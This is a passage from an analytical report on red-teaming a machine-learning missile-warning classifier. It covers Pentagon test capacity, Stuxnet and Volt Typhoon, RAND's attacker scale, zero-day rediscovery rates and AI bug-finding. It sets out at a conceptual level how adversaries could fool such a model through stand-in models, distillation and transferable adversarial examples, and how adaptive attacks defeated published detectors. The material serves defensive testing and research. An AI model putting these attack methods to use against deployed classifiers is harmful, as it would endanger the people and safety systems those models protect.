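The Cyber Assessment Program had recovered nearly all of its positions by then. Most of the operators who carry out the attacks belong to red teams run by the military services, so the order did not directly remove them. The program also completed more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, but that year ended only four months after the order, and much of the work would have been finished or planned before it. The number of positions also doesn't show whether new staff are as experienced as those who left.

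The effects on the rest of the office look more serious. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, which gives Hegseth's argument some support. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Staff told GAO that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the programs had ended or merged with others, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny, but the office also decided that some no longer needed oversight. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast-track acquisition route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years earlier, it had received $10.6 million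 to expand its oversight of such programs.

GAO also asked whether the office needed explicit requirements to oversee classified programs, and more secure workspace for that work. This could matter for a missile-warning AI, because outsiders would be unlikely to notice a gap in the testing of a secret program.

### Red teams for military AI

A team that is good at breaking into networks may not know how to attack a machine-learning model. A network intruder usually wants access, and it is fairly clear whether the attempt worked. But when an attacker sends a false heat signature to a classifier, testers have to decide what counts as success, because making the classifier miss one launch in a thousand might be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another.

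The test office began preparing for this in fiscal 2021, when it expected AI to reach the combatant commands soon. The next year it set up a working group with laboratories, universities and red teams to find suitable methods, measures and tools. In 2023 it held the first tabletop exercises on a technology recommended by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It also helped create a permanent test range for AI. The AI office was arranging to supply models still in development for red teams to practice attacking.

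Progress after that was slow. In January 2025, Bertuca reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the test office (DOT&E) itself thought testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI. In fiscal 2025 the program took part in an event at a Navy laboratory that set AI-enabled attackers against AI-enabled defenders, and it hosted three working groups on assessment methods. But only one of the 72 events in that year's table of activities was an AI assessment. DOT&E gives no figures for how any model performed under attack.

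The office completed a report to Congress that year on how to test whether AI systems can survive attack. It was also working with the AI office, Indo-Pacific Command and others that wanted help assessing AI in fiscal 2026. This work suggests there is demand for testing and should improve later tests, but it is not yet evidence that any particular military model is hard to fool.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, was one of the organizations that wanted help. It has run two programs on AI security. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ran from about 2020 to 2024, paid researchers to develop defenses against adversarial examples and tools to test those defenses. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), announced in 2025, is meant to build a red team that can attack AI in military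 systems under realistic conditions.

The change of emphasis is sensible because a defense that works on altered images in a laboratory may fail in a system with moving sensors and hurried operators. A team like SABER's could in principle attack a warning AI too, but it would need realistic attacks to try and people who understand rocket plumes and infrared satellites.

### The shortage of realistic attacks

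Testers need examples of an attack to measure how often it makes a classifier fail. Ordinary errors are easier to study, because the sensors keep recording fires, sunlight and launches. The false-track filter would process about 60 real events a year. A rival that had designed a rocket burn to fool the filter would have good reason to hide it from the sensors until a war. If American intelligence learned of the design, it might classify the information too highly for the testers to use.

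Even undisguised missiles can be difficult to represent. The test office, DOT&E, is helping to improve the systems that warn aircraft of missiles fired at them. These systems are much smaller than the strategic warning network, and DOT&E reports that they lack adequate data on how a missile looks in infrared after its motor burns out. Researchers have been running simulations and flight tests to fill the gap. If testers don't know how an ordinary missile looks in part of its flight, they would struggle to recognize or imitate one that an enemy has altered.

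A related project has trained machine-learning software to identify missiles fired at aircraft. In a large set of simulated engagements with known threats, the software was faster and more accurate than what is now in service. This is reasonable evidence that it does its normal task better, but weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who has studied it and changed the missile's signature.

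Testers can invent their own attacks by altering old recordings mathematically, simulating unusual plumes or burning specially designed heat sources on a test range. But the altered recordings may show changes that no real rocket could produce, simulations depend on their assumptions, and physical trials are slow and expensive. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a unit within the test office that studies foreign weapons and is developing AI-driven models of them for use in tests.

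Testers normally validate such a model by comparing its output with what it simulates. They could record the launches of a known missile for this purpose, but they would have no data on a deception that a rival has kept secret. If the AI passed tests against the model, the result would cover only the tricks the model's developers had thought of, and the rival might be preparing a different one.

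## How a state prepares an attack in secret: Stuxnet and Volt Typhoon

States rarely leave a public record of how they prepared a cyberattack. Stuxnet, malicious software built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented exception. After it came to light in 2010, security companies took its code apart and worked out much of what its makers had known. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, prepared differently, by getting into American infrastructure networks and staying there. As far as is publicly known, neither attacked a missile-warning system or a machine-learning model, but the two cases give some idea of what a rival could do with years to prepare instead of weeks.

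### Stuxnet from 2005 to 2010

The oldest known version is Stuxnet 0.5. Its makers registered its control servers in November 2005 and disguised them as an advertising agency's website, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, the security company Symantec's 2013 analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but Symantec did not identify it as an early version until after Stuxnet was discovered in 2010.

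Natanz enriched uranium in cascades, which were linked groups of 164 centrifuges with valves operated by Siemens controllers. Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through infected files for Siemens's programming software, which people could pass on by email or USB drive. It compared the labels of the devices under a controller with a built-in description of Natanz, including the number of centrifuges at each of a cascade's 15 stages. If the labels matched the description, it waited about a month for the process to settle and recorded the normal readings. It then replayed those readings while it closed valves.

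A version from June 2009 changed the speed of the centrifuges instead of attacking the valves, and it spread much more aggressively. McDonald and colleagues think the change suggests that the valve attack had not fully met its goals, though it is unclear what that attack achieved. Two more versions followed in March and April 2010. The security company VirusBlokAda reported the worm that June, more than four and a half years after its makers had registered the first servers. The worm's aggressive spread probably helped to expose it. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September, some 60% of them in Iran.

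Outsiders at first underestimated the preparation. In its 2011 dossier, Symantec could confirm only that Stuxnet had existed for about a year before its discovery. It guessed that the full preparation might have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. Version 0.5, identified later, showed that the work had begun years earlier, and McDonald and colleagues say that other versions exist that nobody has recovered. A defender should therefore treat any estimate of preparation based on captured code as a minimum.

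### What the attackers knew, and who they were

Symantec reasoned that the attackers would have needed the plant's design documents, because each plant sets up its controllers differently, and a test environment with the same hardware. The company called this scenario speculation, but the need for detailed knowledge is now hard to doubt, since Stuxnet 0.5 contains a description of the plant. Some of that description, such as the names of several cascade modules, had appeared in public, but public sources probably would not have supplied all of the rest.

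The technical analyses do not establish who wrote Stuxnet. The usual attribution to the United States and Israel comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011) reported in the *New York Times* article *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* that Israel's Dimona nuclear complex had been a testing ground for the operation over the previous two years. According to Reuters' *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes*, the newspaper's sources said Israel had run centrifuges there virtually identical to those at Natanz.

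Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004. An Iranian engineer working for the Dutch then got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic from a front company. The engineer supplied data that Stuxnet's developers needed and later helped get the malware inside. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* attributes the account to four intelligence sources.

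These reports fit the technical evidence fairly well. The request to the Dutch came a year before the first servers, and the reported tests at Dimona overlap with the versions that changed centrifuge speeds. But the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate their own side's role, and outsiders can't check their accounts. Which states were responsible matters less to a defender than the fact that some attacker learned one secret plant in detail and probably rehearsed on similar equipment.

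### The software flaws they used

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Stuxnet is famous for using four in Microsoft Windows, none of which Microsoft had repaired when the worm came to light. But people other than Stuxnet's makers already knew about two of them. Symantec found that an unrelated piece of malware had used one in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009. Microsoft did not repair these two until August and September 2010.

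The attackers also used much simpler methods. Some versions relied on a two-year-old Windows flaw and a default password in Siemens software. GAO found the same kind of password weakness in American weapons. The attackers signed their files with digital certificates from two hardware companies to make the files look legitimate. Symantec thought someone might have physically stolen the certificates, because the two companies had offices close together.

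Version 0.5 got in through a weakness in the Siemens software and did not exploit any flaw in Windows. That weakness has a 2012 number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, but the copy of version 0.5 had reached the scanning service more than four years earlier. A good red team could have found the default password in an afternoon, but would have been much less likely to reproduce the attack on the centrifuges, which depended more on knowledge of the plant than on the number of zero-days.

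### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 the United States and several allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into American infrastructure. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of the warning, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the American agencies report indications that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. iTnews' *Chinese attackers camped on US networks for five years* lists the affected sectors as communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater.

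Volt Typhoon studied each target at length before breaking in and adapted its methods to what it found. Once inside, it used valid accounts and tools already on the network, which left defenders less unfamiliar software to notice. Nextgov's *Chinese hackers embedded in U.S. networks for years, pre-positioning for future attacks* (2024) quotes the agencies as saying the evidence "strongly suggests" that the group was preparing disruptive or destructive attacks. The article also reports that intelligence agencies detected the hacking with a contested surveillance tool. Defenders may therefore learn about a patient intruder by spying on it as well as by testing their own networks.

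The five-year figure applies only to some victims and to their information technology, and an intruder in an office network does not necessarily control a power station. The group's purpose is also an inference, because the group had not yet carried out the attacks the agencies feared. Even so, five years is ten times as long as the six-month campaign that DOT&E described in 2023, and about 130 times as long as a two-week exercise.

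### What these attackers had that a red team lacks

| Advantage | In these cases | What Pentagon red teams have had |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than four and a half years from Stuxnet's first servers to its discovery; at least five years inside some networks for Volt Typhoon | Usually a week or two, sometimes months |
| Espionage | Detailed knowledge of one secret plant, reportedly with help from a spy | Some design documents, but not the most sensitive intelligence about attackers |
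| Replicas | Reported tests on nearly identical centrifuges | A virtual copy of some older NC3 systems, which may never have come into use |
| Freedom from rules | Misused certificates, infected bystanders and an attempt to break machinery | Bans on attacking some contractors' networks and on most real damage |
| Choice of moment | Code that waited for the plant to run steadily; access that officials think China was keeping for later | A scheduled test or exercise |

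A defender can make up for some of these differences with design documents, a faithful copy of the system and a longer test. Timing is harder to reproduce. A rival could wait for a week when a radar is under repair or new software has just been installed, while a red team with a fixed schedule would test during such a week only by luck.

### What a rival could do about a warning AI

A rival that wanted to fool a warning AI would have an advantage that Stuxnet's makers lacked, because it supplies some of the data. It decides what to launch, when to launch it, and what to hide until a war. It also knows exactly what it launched, so its recordings of its missiles may be labeled more reliably than American recordings of them.

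The rival could use those recordings to train a stand-in model. Other ways of copying a model require access to it. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, listed model extraction and distillation among the ways attackers might steal an AI developer's model. In distillation, the attacker collects a model's outputs and trains a second model to imitate them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues warn in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, that this can work even when the original sits in secure hardware. But a rival could not ordinarily query a missile-warning squadron's model the way a customer can query a commercial chatbot. Without a spy or a break-in, the rival would have to guess the type of model, the features it uses and much of the training data.

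Laboratory experiments, mostly on image classifiers, have shown for more than a decade that adversarial examples often transfer between models, even those with different designs. The rate varies widely, but transfer tends to work better when the two models are similar and when the attacker tests an example on several stand-in models at once. Making a second model give a particular wrong answer is usually much harder than making it give any wrong answer.

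That last difference would do little to protect a filter with only two labels, since any mistake about a real launch is the one the rival wants. Other differences would favor the defender. Most laboratory attackers change the numbers in an image directly, while a rival would have to change a rocket's burn, and the effect might not survive the atmosphere, the viewing angle and the American sensor.

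Gekker and colleagues also say that AI agents trained on similar data may be susceptible to the same adversarial inputs. They offer this as a judgment rather than a measurement, while arguing against letting one agent approve another's actions. A defender also could not learn much about infrared recordings from measuring how often attacks on photographs carry over from one model to another. The United States could measure how often attacks carry over to its own system by having one team build stand-in models from only what a rival might have, then trying attacks developed on them against the real model. This would be one of the more useful things a red team could do for a warning AI, although the result would depend on a guess about what the rival has.

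A trick that usually hides one launch might also hide a large attack. Suppose each disguised launch has a 90% chance of getting past the filter and the rival fires 20 missiles. Their chances probably wouldn't be independent, because the missiles would share one trick aimed at one flaw. The trick might work on nearly all of them or on none, in which case the chance of hiding all 20 could stay close to 90%. If the chances were independent, it would be only about 12%.

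### Why a rival might not trust the attack

The best argument against worrying too much about such an attack is that the rival would have to rely on it without knowing whether it worked. The rival would face several obstacles, and a stolen copy of the model would remove some more fully than others.

One obstacle is that the rival normally cannot see the model's output. After a test launch with an altered burn, it would not learn whether the American filter had kept the track or discarded it. Stuxnet's makers had a spy, according to press accounts, and still may have built one version that fell short. A stolen copy of the model would largely remove this obstacle, because the rival could run any recording through it and read the output. But the copy would not show how the radars, the other software and the crew would respond to the same event.

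Rehearsing on the real system is also risky, because every trial would give the United States a recording of the trick, which analysts could add to the training data if they noticed it. With a stolen model, the rival could do most of its rehearsing in private. It would still need to know that a real rocket produces the intended signal in an American satellite's sensors, and flight tests are hard to hide from satellites designed to detect them.

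The defender may also have retrained the model by the day of the attack. Fast16, a sabotage tool whose main parts date from 2005, suggests how much protection this gives. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of the tool, although its name had appeared in a 2017 leak of NSA files and a copy had been on a public scanning site for nearly a decade. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the tool corrupted computer simulations of the explosions that compress uranium in a nuclear weapon. Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* names Iran as the likely target.

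Fast16 carried instructions for up to ten different versions of the simulation software. Symantec infers that the attackers followed the target's updates for years, and that they may have added an older version after the users went back to it. Updating a system therefore doesn't guarantee protection from a state that keeps tracking the updates. Retraining a model could protect it more than an ordinary software update would, because retraining can unpredictably move the boundary between "launch" and "other". A stolen model would start going out of date immediately, but perhaps slowly, because the military can be slow to install updates and a model retrained on nearly the same data might keep the same weakness.

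The fast16 case also offers some support for dual phenomenology. SentinelOne points out that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, but the tool spread to other machines on the same network, which made a second calculation less likely to disagree. Radars and satellites that share little software would be harder to corrupt together than two computers in one office.

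The last obstacle is that the attacker must trust an untested attack in a nuclear crisis. Stealing the model does less to remove this obstacle than the others. Stuxnet's makers could quietly write another version if Stuxnet 0.5 disappointed them, but a state that launched missiles wrongly believing the warning would come late would not get a second try. A stolen model would make the state more confident about one component, but the rest of the warning chain would remain uncertain.

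How much this should reassure a defender depends on what the rival wants from the deception. If its whole plan depends on a late warning, doubt about whether the deception will work could well deter it. If it has decided to attack anyway, that doubt hardly matters, because it loses little by trying an altered burn that might gain a few minutes. Leaders can also be overconfident about a secret weapon. The obstacles are good reasons to expect few attempts, but they are not a bound, because they do not limit what an attempt could achieve.

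### RAND's scale of attackers

To test a system against such a rival, a defender has to specify how capable the rival is. The Pentagon's advanced tier has no numbers, but RAND's 2024 study gives them in a scale of five "operational capacities", or OCs, which rates individual operations instead of countries. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions, which are roughly as follows.

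| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal group or disgruntled employee |
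| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top priority |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Fooling an opponent's missile warning could plausibly be one of those few. If an OC5 operation lasts three years, its team would work about 5.4 million hours, some 26,000 times the labor of five testers working 41 hours each. Most of those hours would probably go to tasks a test team never has to do, such as recruiting spies, so the ratio exaggerates how much more thoroughly the OC5 team would search.

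The scale is easier to use than the Pentagon's tiers, but RAND designed it to describe the theft of AI models from companies, and its list of attacks leaves out the poisoning of training data. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels. Many of the national security experts among them also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even a well-studied case like Stuxnet is hard to place on the scale. Symantec's guess of five to ten developers for six months looks like OC3, while the replicas and spies in the press reports suggest OC4 or OC5.

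Gekker and colleagues concluded that AI developers can generally buy red-teaming at the OC3 and OC4 levels, though it is often expensive, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5, the top of the scale. They relied on expert judgment rather than a trial. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclosed that the firm could profit if people adopt the recommendations. RAND asked its reviewers to look for signs of that bias. The conclusion is plausible anyway, because a company cannot legally bribe a rival's engineers or tap a country's telephone network.

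The finding is about commercial services, and a government team could use classified tools and intelligence that no company has. But DOT&E has reported shortcomings in its own red teams, so they seem unlikely to fully simulate OC5 either.

Gekker and colleagues propose to make up part of the difference by giving the red team what a top-level attacker would eventually get. The team would start with an insider's credentials, full knowledge of the system, entry to the building, and the network access a zero-day would provide. The test's specification would also state how many person-years of expert work it requires, so that an organization could not claim compliance after a weak exercise. For a warning AI, the equivalent would be to give the team the model, the training data and the sensors' characteristics on the first day.

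Like the design documents in GAO's tests, such a start would make a failed attack more informative but would not show how hard the access is to get. No one can give a red team the skills that define OC5, which RAND describes as years ahead of what is publicly known. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that this expertise is scarce and that a specification has to compensate for the scarcity. A team given every document and password can still try only the methods it knows or can invent.

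## Secret stocks of software flaws: RAND's zero-day data and AI bug-finding

A red team that finds a software flaw and gets it fixed weakens a rival only if the rival knew about that flaw or would have found it later. A state can keep a private stock of zero-days for years, so a defender wants to know how often its own search finds the same ones. Two studies from 2017 help estimate this, but their headline rates differ by a factor of two or more. AI has since made searching much cheaper, which could help either side.

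### 207 exploits from an anonymous group

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that one research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They gave the group the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable proxy for part of what an advanced attacker might hold.

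Three analysts used the group's records of each flaw to search the internet for signs that anyone else had found it. By March 2016, the flaws behind 83 of the exploits, or 40%, were public. Outsiders had disclosed 75 of these, and BUSBY had disclosed the other 8. Ordinary revisions had removed another 21 from the latest version of the software, apparently without anyone recognizing them as security flaws. The rest were still secret or of uncertain status.

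Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from the 127 exploits that had a clear status and a known discovery date. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years from the group's discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model in which the chance of discovery stays constant over time.

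They also calculated what share of the stock outsiders would expose in a year if the owner regularly threw out the exposed flaws. The median across one-year periods was 5.76%, but the share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

These two results do not agree well. If the chance of discovery is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of about 13.5%, more than twice the median. This is probably partly because a median gives little weight to the worst years. The lifetime estimate also leaves out flaws that revisions removed and those whose status was uncertain. For a question about a decade, the lifetime estimate is probably the better guide because it follows flaws over many years.

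The sample is also limited to one group, which held back an estimated 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Those may have been among its best. Other people may also have known about some of the flaws that looked secret without disclosing them.

The most important limit is that Ablon and Bogart could not get a second private stock to compare with BUSBY's. Instead, they measured how often the public found BUSBY's flaws and used that as a rough guide to what a rival might find, which they admit rests on a weak assumption. The comparison is more direct for a defender, because BUSBY can stand for the rival and the public for everyone who helps the defender by reporting flaws. But "the public" means software companies and independent researchers all over the world, and a red team with a few weeks on a network would probably find a much smaller share of a rival's flaws.

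### Why another study found higher rates

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a software developer. They examined 2,679 records of serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software and found that 12.7% of the flaws had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a cryptography library. These are the revised figures from October 2017. The first version, published that July, had rates about three points higher for the two browsers, partly because it counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated.

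The two studies drew on different sets of flaws. BUSBY chose its flaws for use in operations, while Herr and colleagues' records cover whatever people reported, which probably includes more flaws that are easy to find. Private and public researchers may also search in different ways. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes, often finds different flaws than an expert reading the code would.

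Herr and colleagues also defined rediscovery differently from Ablon and Bogart. They counted any flaw that two parties found independently, and those parties might have been using similar tools on the same program in the same month. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart counted only cases in which the public found a flaw that a private group already had.

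Herr and colleagues measured the share of flaws that someone else reported before a patch became public, although they sometimes describe these figures as yearly rates. Hardly anyone has a reason to report a flaw again once its patch is public, so the figures miss later rediscoveries and are risky to extend over ten years.

RAND's sample is closer to a rival's stock, though Herr and colleagues' data are larger and other researchers can check them. Herr and colleagues decline to say how far their rates apply to flaws that intelligence agencies hold. They do mention a little evidence from a real state's stock, a leak of NSA tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in that leak (20%), but nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock the leak covered. Similarly, other people already knew about two of the four Windows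 zero-days that Stuxnet used.

### Five flaws over ten years

Suppose a rival holds five flaws in the software around a warning AI, and any one of them would let it in. Suppose also that defenders fix every flaw someone else finds, and that each flaw has the same chance of being found every year, independent of the others.

At a discovery rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw has a 94.3% chance of staying undiscovered each year. Its chance of staying undiscovered for ten years is 0.943^10, or about 56%, so there is a 44% chance that someone finds it. The chance that all five are found is 0.44^5, or under 2%. The table repeats the calculation for higher rates.

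| Yearly chance of discovery | Basis for the rate | One given flaw found within ten years | All five found | At least one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Median of one-year periods in RAND's sample | 44% | Under 2% | 98% |
| 12.7% | Overall share of duplicate reports, treated as a yearly rate | 74% | 23% | 77% |
| 13.5% | Average life of 6.9 years in RAND's sample | 77% | 26% | 74% |
| 20% | Close to the share for Android | 89% | 57% | 43% |

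Even at 20% a year, the rival has a 43% chance of still holding a usable flaw after a decade. It could also keep adding to the stock. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw.

The assumption of independence matters at least as much as the rate. Several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, other researchers rush to search the same part of the code for more. In the extreme case, finding any one of the five flaws would lead to the other four. The chance of losing all five would then equal the chance of losing at least one, which is 95% even at the lowest rate in the table. A careful rival would therefore spread its stock over unrelated programs.

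These rates also come from software that many people examine. Far fewer outsiders see the custom code in a missile-warning system, so flaws there may last longer. But the rival would also have a harder time getting that code, and might start out knowing of fewer flaws.

### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. In June,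 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and it publishes running totals for them. In May, Coopersmith (2026) recorded these totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
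|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Not all of those reports need a patch. By Anthropic's November count, maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and these may include false alarms. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them.

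Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average probably leaves out the slow repairs. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once the repair is in the project's own code, but users may not install it until much later.

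Others have questioned the numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had not released the details. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That count probably understates the repairs, because Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after a waiting period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified. It also noted that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

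The criticism that the model overrates severity is stronger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the model's and the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. But even if half of the flaws rated serious were minor, the search would still have found thousands of serious ones within a few months.

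The effect seems to reach beyond one company's project. Epoch AI, a research group, found a spike in the flaws that 21 large software organizations disclosed. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, though perhaps not all. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defense, said in a September talk that the number of zero-days had grown "by a factor of ten". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reported the remark, which is not a published count.

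### Could AI empty a rival's stock?

The hopeful argument is that a rival spent years and a lot of skilled labor on its stock, while a defender can now search the same software cheaply. The defender also has the source code and can search it before release, when fixing a flaw doesn't require updating systems in the field. If the rival uses similar models, the two sides may find many of the same flaws. There are some signs of such overlap. VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another AI bug-finding team, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report reached them. These examples don't give a rate of overlap, because nobody knows how many flaws both searches could have found.

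The overlap may be smaller for flaws that human experts found years ago by unusual methods. The defender would also have to find nearly all of the rival's flaws to bound what it could do. To have a 95% chance of finding all five flaws in the earlier example, the defender's search would need about a 99% chance of finding each one. If the rival held 50 flaws and the search had a 90% chance of finding each, the rival would be left with only about five on average, but the chance of finding all 50 would be about 0.5%.

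The total number of flaws also matters. Ablon and Bogart thought the low overlap in their data could mean that flaws are very plentiful or very hard to find. If they are plentiful, a defender could fix thousands without fixing most of those in the rival's stock. Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws to its list between September and early November, so the supply had not obviously begun to run out, though the company may have been scanning new projects or using better models. A more useful test would be to search the same program repeatedly with equally strong models and see whether the number of new flaws falls toward zero.

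### Or refill it?

A rival can run the same kind of search without having to confirm every result, write reports or wait for volunteers to make repairs, and a single good flaw may be enough. AI also makes minor flaws more useful. Stanton warned that an attacker could now chain together several that seem insignificant.

Patches can also help the rival, because they show where a flaw was while systems that haven't installed them are still exposed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret for a while gives less protection. Under the usual convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after a patch becomes available. A weapon system whose updates take months to test, like one in GAO's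 review, could still have the flaw after its details are public.

The number of known, unpatched flaws in a system at any time is roughly the rate at which relevant flaws become public multiplied by the time it takes to install each patch. If two flaws a month affect a system and each patch takes six months to install, about 12 known flaws are open. If flaws are found ten times as fast, about 120 are open unless patches are also installed faster. These numbers are only an illustration. One update can close many flaws at once, and an attacker still needs a way to reach the system.

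People limit how quickly the repairs can happen. The OpenJS Foundation's security team handles flaws in JavaScript software, where unpaid volunteers do most of the work. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the team stopped work for almost three weeks from 17 September to rest. It had already published 34 flaws that month, more than in any previous month.

Organizations that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic reported that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and said they were fast largely because they did not depend on volunteers. The Pentagon can set priorities for its own software but relies on contractors and open-source projects for much of the rest. Stanton said the military had deferred maintenance on its networks for three decades and could no longer put off patches.

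The balance probably depends on how quickly a system's owner can update it. For a contractor's office network or a cloud service, AI search is likely to remove more of a rival's options than it adds, if the owner installs patches promptly. For a radar site that gets new software once or twice a year, it could easily add more than it removes for some time. Nobody has published patching times for missile-warning systems, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which case they resemble more.

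### Why the learned model is different

These findings apply to the conventional software around a warning AI, such as the operating system, the programs that decode satellite data, the library that loads the model and the display on an operator's screen. Fixing flaws in this software is valuable whatever model is used, because an intruder might not need to fool the model.

A flaw in ordinary code can usually be traced to specific lines. Two people can find the same flaw, and a programmer can rewrite those lines and test that the old exploit no longer works. So it makes sense to count flaws, measure how often people rediscover them, and ask whether a stock is running out.

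When a learned model mistakes a specially shaped rocket burn for a fire, the mistake comes from the boundary it learned between rocket burns and fires, rather than from a faulty line of code. If a red team finds one burn that fools the model, developers can retrain the model on it, but a slightly different burn might still work. There may be no sensible way to count the remaining adversarial examples, because each one can have endless small variations.

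Even if AI search found every zero-day in a rival's stock, and every patch reached the warning system the same day, a rocket burn shaped to fool the classifier would work as well as before.

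## Machine-learning defenses that held in testing and failed later

Developers can try to train a model so that no such rocket burn fools it. Over the past decade, researchers have published many similar defenses for other models, and many passed their inventors' tests but failed when someone else attacked them. The evidence comes from image classifiers, chatbots and a program that plays the board game Go, so it doesn't directly concern missile warning. But a warning AI would also be a learned model, and some of the tests took thousands of hours.

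### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Among well-studied systems, programs that label photographs are the most similar to classifiers that label infrared recordings. Researchers usually attack these programs with the gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would alter the model's score for the correct label. A computer uses it to adjust the image step by step, lowering that score until the label changes. The altered image often looks the same to a person, and the search takes little computing power.

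In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. The inventors had mostly tested their detectors on images designed to fool only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. An attack like this, designed with knowledge of the particular defense, is called an adaptive attack.

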